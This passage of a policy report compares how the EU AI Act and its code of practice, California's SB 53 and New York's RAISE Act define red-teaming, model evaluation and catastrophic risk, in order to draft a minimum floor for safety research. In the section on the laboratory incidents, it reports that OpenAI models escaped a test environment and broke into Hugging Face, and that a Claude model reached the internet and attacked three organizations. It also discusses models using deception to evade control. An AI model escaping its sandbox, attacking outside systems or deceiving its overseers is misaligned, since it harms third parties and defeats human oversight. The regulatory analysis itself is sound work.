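- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports a Commission summary that lists threats to fundamental rights as a fifth item. The code includes fundamental rights in a wider list of risk types, which companies use to identify further risks themselves.

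Signatories have to run model evaluations for each risk. The code names eight kinds of method as examples. Some fit better under safety testing and others under safety research, as the last column below shows.

| Method | What people do | Usually |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer sets | Put fixed questions to the model | Testing |
| Task-based evaluations | Give the model a job, such as exploiting a software flaw | Testing |
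| Benchmarks | Score the model on shared tasks that allow comparison | Testing |
| Red-teaming and other adversarial testing | Attack the model or try to provoke bad behavior | Testing |
| Human uplift studies | Compare what people achieve with and without the model | Either |
| Model organisms | Train a model to have a known defect, then study it | Research |
| Simulations | Observe the model in an artificial setting | Either |
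| Proxy evaluations for classified material | Use harmless stand-ins for secret or dangerous knowledge | Testing |

The term "model organisms" comes from biology, where scientists study fruit flies to learn about other animals. The deliberately misaligned models in OpenAI's 2023 plan were model organisms. OpenAI classed their use as adversarial testing, but the code lists model organisms and adversarial testing separately, which is more useful to a drafter. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing, without a fixed script, to find unexpected behavior.

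The code requires full evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, with results that are accurate within the test, informative about behavior outside it, and reproducible by other researchers. It also requires "model elicitation", which the glossary defines as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" and other traits so that testers can measure their full range. Testers may give a model better tools, more time to reason or extra training, because a hostile user might do the same. Signatories can run lighter checks during development without meeting these standards.

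The glossary defines "deception", "near miss" and "including", but not red-teaming, adversarial testing, safety or research. Its definition of model evaluation is circular: model evaluation is a "systemic risk assessment technique", and systemic risk assessment is a process that includes risk analysis, of which model evaluation is one element. Elsewhere the chapter recommends "frequent red-teaming" to check a company's networks and physical access controls. This is the older, computer-security sense of the term, so red-teaming has two meanings in the code, as it does in NIST's publications.

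### Safeguards and outside evaluators

The code's safety mitigations include filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it to vetted users first. A company can also give others tools for reducing the risk.

The later items are much more ambitious and include high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behavior, methods for making groups of AI agents safe together, ways to make a model's reasoning transparent, and defenses against a model that can subvert its other safeguards. These are still research problems, so a company that wants a quantitative guarantee for a large language model has to work on inventing it. The code requires signatories to implement appropriate safeguards, but a company can rely on filters and refusals without working on the harder items.

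The code also lists monitoring as a safety mitigation and sets no limit on how much of the total it can make up. If a floor included every mitigation on that list, OpenAI's costly monitoring system would count in full.

Signatories also have to bring in independent external evaluators before release. The glossary excludes anyone who depends on the company financially, operationally or through its management. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already passed. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, but in that case it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

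After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, if any, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The code gives eleven examples of monitoring after release. One of them, supporting scientific study of the model by academics and civil society groups, comes close to funding independent research, but a signatory can choose others.

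### The provisions on resources

Measure 8.2 is the closest the code comes to setting a minimum level of resources for managing systemic risk. Companies must ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for this work, and those resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The measure lists four kinds: human resources, financial resources, access to information and knowledge, and computational resources. A legislature could set a minimum for three of these, namely staff, money and compute.

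Other provisions apply the same idea to particular tasks.

| Provision | Who or what gets the resources | What the company must provide | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 8.2 | People responsible for systemic risk | Appropriate staff, money, information and compute | None |
| Appendix 3.4 | Teams that evaluate models | Adequate compute, staff, engineering support, model access and time | 20 business days, as an example |
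| Appendix 3.5 | Independent external evaluators | Adequate access, information, time and other resources | As for internal teams |
| Commitment 9 | Processes for tracking and reporting incidents | Resources appropriate to the incident's severity | None |
| Measure 7.3 | The AI Office, which enforces the rules | A description of the resources that evaluators received | None |

According to Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analyzing an evaluation for most risks and methods. This is the only number given for resources. The appendix does not specify how many people or chips an evaluation should have.

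The 20 business days alone would set a very low minimum for a large company's effort. If a company assigned three people to each of the four named risks for that long, it would use 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 working days. With 2,000 technical staff who each work 220 days a year, it would have 440,000 working days available, so evaluating one model would take about 0.05 percent of them and evaluating five a year would take 0.27 percent. A real company would probably use more people, and the code might require it to, because staffing also has to be adequate.

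The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A company that judges its models to be fairly safe can therefore spend little, however large it grows, while one with a dangerous model might have to spend far more than any minimum percentage would require. Tying effort to danger in this way is a considerable advantage over a flat percentage. But the company makes the first judgment of how dangerous its model is, and if it spends less on the assessment, it is less likely to discover that the model is dangerous.

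Appendix 3.4 covers only assessment. It includes time to design evaluations, so inventing a new test for a model would count, but research into how a model works internally would count only as part of an evaluation. Measure 8.2 is broader because managing a risk includes mitigating it, and the glossary's entry for "appropriate" allows for methods beyond the state of the art. But it concerns risks from the signatory's own models, so a company that funded no research on controlling future, more capable systems would not obviously breach the measure.

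The people who receive resources under Measure 8.2 are hard to count because the code spreads responsibility for systemic risk across the whole company. Its examples of suitable risk "owners" include the head of research and the head of product, who run capability research. A minimum resource requirement that counted everything going to people with responsibility for systemic risk could include most of the company's budget.

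The chapter's recitals, which explain its aims without creating duties, go further than its measures. In them, signatories recognize that assessing and mitigating systemic risk deserves "significant investment of time and resources", and that the chapter should encourage them to advance the state of the art in safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, had joined the call in 2023 for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but the final text specifies no such share.

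### What the code binds companies to do

The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not listed as signatories. Companies that do not sign must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

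Under the code's statement of objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. European lawmakers amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. A recital in the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and notes that, unlike official European standards, they give no presumption of conformity. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through a binding implementing act. Measure 8.2 is therefore less likely to become binding law by that route than it was in 2025.

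The amendments otherwise left this part of the Act unchanged. They mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added two prohibitions, on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, lists no changes on systemic risk, Article 55 or the research exemptions. A recital on the new prohibitions allows "red-teaming and evaluation activities" to check that a system complies, again without defining red-teaming. Another recital tells the Commission to give its AI Office "adequate" human, financial and technical resources, but does not specify amounts for these either.

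The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported just before the change that the responsible unit had 36 people. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu summarizes the procedure, in force since 10 August, for accessing models, appointing independent experts and handling cases that may end in a fine.

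If European law ever set a floor, the Commission could use its existing power to demand documents and check how a company had calculated its share. For now it has other priorities. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, on the first requests for information, which concern security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

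### Whether the Act reaches the laboratory

The first serious dispute about these powers is over research and testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three outside organizations. The Commission requested information from both companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act applies at all to models that escape during testing.

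Three provisions support the view that Article 55 does not apply to unreleased models. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a literal reading, an unreleased model is not a general-purpose model under the Act, so it cannot be one with systemic risk, and Article 55 does not apply to it.

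Supporters of a wider reading cite the end of Article 2(8), which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. Neither company planned to test its model on strangers' computers, but the model ended up there. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

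The wording of Article 55 also supports the Commission's position. Providers must assess risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, and one of the Act's recitals calls for evaluations before a model's first release. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* likewise describes evaluation before release as a requirement of the Act. Such a duty would be odd if the law did not cover what happens before release.

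There is disagreement over whether Article 55 regulates the development of a model or only sets conditions for selling it. A good argument for the narrower reading is that a company can meet a duty to have evaluated its model by the day of release without giving the regulator any authority over how it ran its laboratory before then. The text supports both readings, and no court appears to have chosen between them.

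MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, but The Next Web's July report identified one of the two as Sol, the company's flagship model. If Sol was already on the market, the exemption for work before release would not cover tests on it. Both companies had also signed the code, which applies throughout a model's life, including development before release, and recommends isolated environments to stop models from copying themselves to outside systems. The code's weak legal standing limits how far the Commission can rely on it.

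Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case decisions do not give companies enough legal certainty. He said lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption did cover such incidents. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, doubted that the AI Office has strong enough tools even where the Act applies, and said that it cannot keep a model off the European market. Article 93 does let the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the penalty for refusing is a fine, which supports his broader doubt about the Office's tools.

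The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings, but it could do so in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

The exemption matters for a floor because most safety research and nearly all capability research take place before a model's release, or on models that no company ever sells. A floor has to measure both, so a European version could not simply borrow the Act's scope. Article 2(8) also puts research, testing and development into one exempt category, because lawmakers had no need to tell them apart, but a floor statute has to separate all three. The "sole purpose" test in Article 2(6) would be a very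 strict way to keep commercial work out of the numerator, since even a company that studies how to make its models honest usually hopes to sell them.

The exemptions don't cover all work described as research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns academics that the Act has effects outside the EU and that researchers must meet all of its obligations where no exception applies. If a legislature reused the Act's concept of research, its own law would have the same uncertain boundaries.

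### The European terms under the five tests

Different parts of the Act and the code would fail as a basis for a floor in different places.

| Term | Describes an activity? | Reaches research? | Keeps out capability work? | Measurable? | Resists relabeling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | No | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial testing, Article 55 | Yes | Barely | Mostly | Only with added rules | Partly |
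| Model evaluation, code | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Better than most |
| Safety mitigations, code | Yes | Partly | Weakly | Poorly | Weakly |
| Resources for systemic risk, Measure 8.2 | Partly | Unclear | No | Partly | Weakly |

The definition of model evaluation is the best overall, and it covers research such as model organisms and uplift studies. The code also provides time for designing new tests. The definition's main limit is that the glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Researchers often study small models because the experiments are cheaper and easier to repeat, and this work would count only if it contributed to the assessment of a large model.

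Model evaluation does not exclude capability work, because it includes elicitation. Suppose a team spends 10,000 chip-hours on elicitation, building software that lets a model carry out longer hacking tasks, and another 1,000 measuring how well the model does. All 11,000 hours rightly count as evaluation, because testing a poorly equipped model would understate the danger. But the company may be able to use much of the same software in its next coding product. A floor that counted elicitation without a limit would give the company compliance credit for product development.

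The code goes further on measurement than the 2023 US definition, because signatories must describe in their reports to the AI Office what access and resources their evaluation teams received. But the code requires only a description, so a paragraph saying that the compute budget was generous would probably be enough. The Commission could get more by asking for figures, if the company had kept them. The public would see little either way, since companies publish only summaries of these reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

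The code's standards of rigor give some protection against companies relabeling routine quality checks as full evaluations. A company that did this would have to defend the checks as valid and reproducible and give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would take some work. The standards do not cover the lighter checks that companies run during development, so a floor that relied on the code would need to exclude or cap those checks.

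Even a company that counted honestly would include the evaluations that Article 55 already requires. If the EU set a floor of 5 percent, and a company's compulsory evaluations and safeguards already took up 5 percent, the floor would not require any new research.

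## California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It mostly requires the largest developers to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk and then follow it, whereas the EU requires them to test their models. The developers largely decide what the plan contains. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same wording to define catastrophic risk, so anyone drafting a research floor in the United States would probably look at SB 53's definition first.

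### Catastrophic risk

The definition is in section 22757.11(c) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. The work can be developing, storing, using or deploying the model, so a company can create a catastrophic risk with a model it has never released. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

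- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk has three exclusions. It leaves out information that the public can already get in a "substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, anything the federal government lawfully does, and harm that a model and other software cause together, unless the model's own contribution was material. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

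Published summaries sometimes misstate SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the casualty threshold and the three behaviors as four alternatives, but the statute requires both the large harm and one of the behaviors. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions deaths but omits serious injuries.

The Act does not define "foreseeable", "material" or "serious injury". If one model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an incident with 60 casualties, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one with 10 million, the expected casualties are 0.6 and 100. The first risk is more material if "material" refers to likelihood alone, but the second is far more material if it refers to likelihood multiplied by severity. The EU AI Act resolves this ambiguity by defining risk as a combination of probability and severity.

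### Some invented cases

The definition covers the risk of an event rather than the event itself, so the question for each case below is whether a foreseeable and material risk of that event would qualify.

| Invented case | Qualifies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a toxin, and the release kills 40 people and seriously injures 20 | Yes | Deaths and serious injuries add up to 60 |
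| The same release kills 30 and seriously injures 20 | No | 50 is not "more than 50" |
| A model acting alone attacks a power grid; 45 people die and the damage is $900 million | No | The two thresholds do not combine |
| A model acting alone destroys bank records worth $300 million, and the bank's shares lose $4 billion | No | Lost share value does not count |
| A hacker directs a model step by step through an attack that does $3 billion of damage | Probably not | A human supervised the attack |
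| Models acting alone commit 200 unconnected frauds of $10 million each | No | There is no single incident |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert help with weapons of mass destruction, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model carries them out more or less by itself. This may surprise people, since a criminal using a capable AI assistant is a common picture of AI cyber risk.

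The frauds total two billion dollars, twice the threshold. If one gang had used one model for all 200, a regulator could argue that the whole campaign was a single incident, and courts must construe the Act liberally. But an earlier draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the legislature removed the last two terms. A court would probably conclude that legislators meant to exclude such campaigns.

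The exclusion for public information is harder to apply. Suppose a model repeats a published account of how to make a chemical weapon, and the attack that follows kills 60 people. If the attacker could have found much the same account in a library, the exclusion applies. Now suppose the model combines fragments from 30 papers into one procedure and explains why the attacker's first two batches failed. The procedure isn't public in a substantially similar form, even though every fragment is, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The legislature seems to have wanted this result. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, contrasts a search engine, which can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can put the information together and guide the user through production. A developer also can't claim the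 exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, because the other source must not be a foundation model.

### Frontier models and large developers

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It becomes a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 2 × 10²⁵ to refine therefore crosses the line:

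$$9 \times 10^{25} + 2 \times 10^{25} = 1.1 \times 10^{26}$$

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has started to. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute, so a company that makes small changes to somebody else's frontier model does not qualify. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

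Sources disagree about how many models exceeded 10²⁶ operations when the law passed. Brookings says none had, and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites outside analysts who say a few had, including some from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie's account is more plausible. If Brookings were right, the largest models would have been well below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which the chairs of the EU code expected 5 to 15 providers to reach.

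A compute threshold can miss dangerous models. Carnegie notes that DeepSeek's models fell below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More efficient training could also put riskier models below the threshold. Brookings reports a worry that companies might stay just below it or arrange their business to avoid the revenue test, though counting affiliates makes that harder. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue test, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too.

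### Critical safety incidents

The Act has a separate term, "critical safety incident", for events that a frontier developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
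- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only deception is reportable before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign government copied a model's weights and no one was injured, the developer would have nothing to report under this section. An escape like the one in 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, would be reportable only if it injured someone, led to harm on the billion-dollar scale or involved deception of the kind described.

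A model's deception does not count as a "critical safety incident" if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is the closest the Act comes to distinguishing testing from ordinary use. Under another provision, giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it. Neither provision defines "evaluation".

A drafter who borrows from SB 53 also has to choose between two versions of its terms. The Act's whistleblower protections, in California's Labor Code, define catastrophic risk again with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", so that version has no compute threshold for the model itself. A reference to "catastrophic risk as defined in SB 53" would therefore be ambiguous.

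### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, which the Act defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its use of third parties, its cybersecurity and the risks from models it uses internally.

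The Act does not define "assess" or "mitigate", and it does not use the terms "red-teaming", "safety testing" or "safety research". The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill prescribed no standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A company can comply whether it runs 5 tests or 500, provided that it describes its approach to the required subjects and then follows it.

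When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments and their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. The developer doesn't have to disclose how many people, dollars or chips the work took, whereas the EU code requires a description of the resources that evaluators received.

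The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

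This arrangement gives developers a reason to promise little, since each added commitment is another they could break. The Act partly offsets this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a thin framework would also embarrass the developer that published it. A minimum research requirement that counted work done under the framework would instead give developers a reason to promise more.

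### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 succeeds the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but objected that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report shaped the new bill.

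The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed an intermediate version in July 2025. The table compares the three texts and includes the amendments the bill's author accepted in that committee.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 100, then cut to 50 | More than 50 |
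| Damage | At least $500 million for most harms | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Several linked events | A series of cyberattacks could count | A scheme or course of conduct could count | Single incident only |
| Help for human hackers | Counted if it was precise instructions | Counted | Does not count |
| Other grave harms | Counted if comparably severe | Not covered | Not covered |
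| Testing | The developer had to specify a testing procedure | The developer had to describe its testing procedures | No mention of testing |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Power to change who is covered | A state agency | The attorney general | The legislature |

The casualty threshold became easier to meet during 2025, but most other changes narrowed the bill. The July version defined catastrophic risk as harm involving a "dangerous capability", which it defined separately as a model's capacity to do any of four things. By September, the drafters had moved that list into the definition of catastrophic risk and reduced it to three behaviors.

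This made the statute shorter but less useful for setting a floor. An engineer can test whether a model has a capability, but whether that capability creates a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards it has and how well the world is defended. A law could have defined "testing for dangerous capabilities" fairly clearly, and an accountant could have identified the staff who did it.

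The audit duty might have produced some of the records needed for a minimum standard. Auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support a conclusion. The July committee compared developers without auditors to students who grade their own exams, but it accepted that there were too few qualified auditors and postponed the duty to 2030 so that a market could develop. By September, the bill no longer included the audit duty or whistleblower protection for contractors. The committee noted that removing this protection would leave outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected.

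CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, finds that across the country, too, the strictest proposals failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it formalized what the company and several rivals already did. A research floor would require something most developers have not publicly agreed to do, so California's experience gives little reason to expect that it would pass easily.

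### The yearly review and CalCompute

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those would be good criteria for a floor as well. But the department can only advise the legislature. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules themselves. The required review also leaves out the definition of catastrophic risk, so the three behaviors it lists could stay the same while the compute threshold changes.

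The Act aims to increase research only through CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. A consortium of 14 members, from universities, labor organizations, public interest groups and the technology field, would design it and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature appropriates money for them.

The Assembly committee wanted CalCompute because universities lack the computing power to study the most advanced models, and it expected the cluster to support safety testing. The statute's aim is broader: "fostering research and innovation that benefits the public", which would also cover, for example, a project to predict crop yields. The statute leaves the consortium to recommend a process for choosing users and projects. If that process gave priority to safety, California would need a working test of what counts as safety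 research, and a floor could perhaps use the same test.

### What developers count as assessment

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its frontier AI framework in California and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. Under this document, a risk assessment can draw on model evaluations, outside research, literature reviews, market analyses, consultation with experts, lessons from other models, monitoring after release and investigations of incidents. Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations to see whether a model may have reached a new risk tier. Outside evaluations and red-teaming by human experts can then provide further evidence.

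Only some of these activities are research in the ordinary sense. Reading the literature on pathogens informs an assessment but is unlikely to produce a new safety method. The framework also contains plans for actual research. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, and most of its risk tiers for loss of control as subject to substantial change. It says it will continue to research how models might contribute to nuclear and radiological threats.

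OpenAI's framework is broader than California's definition in some places. It covers the manipulation of public opinion and AI help for human hackers, probably because the EU code requires both. It looks narrower in its description of severe harm, which mentions "greater than 50 fatalities" but not serious injuries. The toxin release that killed 40 people and injured 20 would not fit that example, though the word "including" before the figure leaves room for such cases.

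Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the Act took effect. The framework covers cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, AI sabotage and loss of control, with tiers for evaluating a model's capabilities in each area. Anthropic keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary and which can go further than the law. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework alongside its newer legal framework. Both companies can therefore do safety work that their legal frameworks don't mention. A floor that counted only work under those frameworks would exclude this work, at least until the companies rewrote them.

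The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, developed fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It still finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. SB 53 lets each company choose its own commitments, so such gaps are to be expected.

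### Whether the definition is too narrow

The most obvious omission from the definition is slow harm. The Assembly committee's analysis describes job losses, the concentration of power in a few companies, mass persuasion that undermines democracy, and flaws in a widely used model that spread through hospitals and banks. Few of these would arise from a single incident involving one of the three behaviors. A model that made millions of people slightly more gullible over ten years could do more damage than a billion-dollar theft and still fall outside the definition.

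Some developers had set a similar limit themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's framework that limits catastrophic outcomes to those that are "instantaneous or irremediable". This definition covers slightly more slow harms than the Act's, since damage that builds up gradually can become impossible to repair.

The Act's causation test has drawn the opposite complaint, that it is too broad. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the version of New York's RAISE Act then awaiting the governor's decision required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor". SB 53 requires only that the developer's activities would "materially contribute". If a company releases a model's weights, a stranger removes its safeguards, and a terrorist uses the altered version to build a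 weapon, the release may well have contributed materially, even though two other people made the decisive choices. The business groups wanted the Act to exclude models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but the legislature did not add that exclusion.

Defenders of the narrow term rely on the idea of marginal risk, which the governor's experts recommended. They say a law about frontier models should concentrate on dangers that older technologies, such as search engines, did not already pose. The Assembly committee argued that each listed behavior used to require expert knowledge. This argument is convincing for biological weapons and large cyberattacks, but less so for theft, which has never required much training. The committee's stronger argument is that a high threshold confines the law to the most dire situations, so regulators and companies do not spend their limited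 attention on ordinary faults.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the Act with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. The analysis also questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. A better definition would not answer that objection, because the Act would still mainly require companies to publish what they do.

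A narrow definition of risk is useful for a spending floor because a company could hardly count content moderation as research on catastrophic risk, whereas the EU's wider concept of systemic risk might allow it. However, research on mass persuasion or economic disruption would usually not count either. A legislature could reasonably accept that if it wanted the floor to fund work on weapons and loss of control, and left the other problems to other laws.

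### SB 53 under the five tests

"Catastrophic risk" refers to a danger rather than an activity, so it fails the first test. "Assessing" and "mitigating" catastrophic risk are activities, but the Act lets the developer decide what they involve.

The phrase "research intended to reduce catastrophic risk" would cover a good deal of research, including experiments on small models whose results might help control large ones. But the word "foreseeable" could exclude some projects. Bengio and colleagues wanted research into failures so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, and a strict auditor might decide that such dangers were not yet foreseeable or material.

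The phrase would not exclude capability work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes the model less likely to evade control, the third listed behavior, and also easier to sell. The Act has no rule for dividing the cost of this training between the two purposes.

The resources used in an assessment are harder to measure under SB 53 than under the EU code, because a developer can comply with SB 53 without recording them. An auditor who wanted the number of chip-hours would have to rely on whatever records the company kept.

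SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk only partly protects against relabeling. A developer that classifies a project as research on its own catastrophic risks may be conceding that its models pose a foreseeable and material danger of mass casualties. Its lawyers would dislike that, especially if someone later sued, so the label carries a legal risk that "red-teaming" does not. But a drafter who counted all work under the developer's framework would remove most of that protection, because the developer can describe precautions there in general terms without admitting that any particular model is dangerous.

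The developer can also amend the framework. Suppose a company uses 2 percent of its compute on evaluations, 4 percent on monitoring and 9 percent on training its models to follow instructions. If its framework lists only the first two, 6 percent of its compute counts. The company could add instruction training as a mitigation for loss of control and publish the new framework within 30 days with a justification, which might be true. It could then report 15 percent without changing its engineers' work.

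## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California. New York's legislature first passed its own text in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. That text covered safety testing in more detail than any of the three state laws now does, but the legislature later replaced it with one based on SB 53. Illinois adopted the shared wording in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit, which a research floor would probably need too.

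### Two texts of one Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed both houses on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, a common arrangement in New York known as a chapter amendment. The amending bill passed the Senate on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

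The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after the first signature. It appears to have been in force for eight days before the amendment moved the starting date to 1 January 2027. On that date, the amendment repeals the June text and substitutes the new one.

Many pages still describe the old text. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), an entry in a legal database, shows it with the March date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, July 2026) still gave New York a threshold of 100 casualties and a $100 million test for training costs, both from the repealed version. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) found that California's law gave a state agency the broader regulatory authority. That was reasonable in October 2025, but New York's agency now has much more authority.

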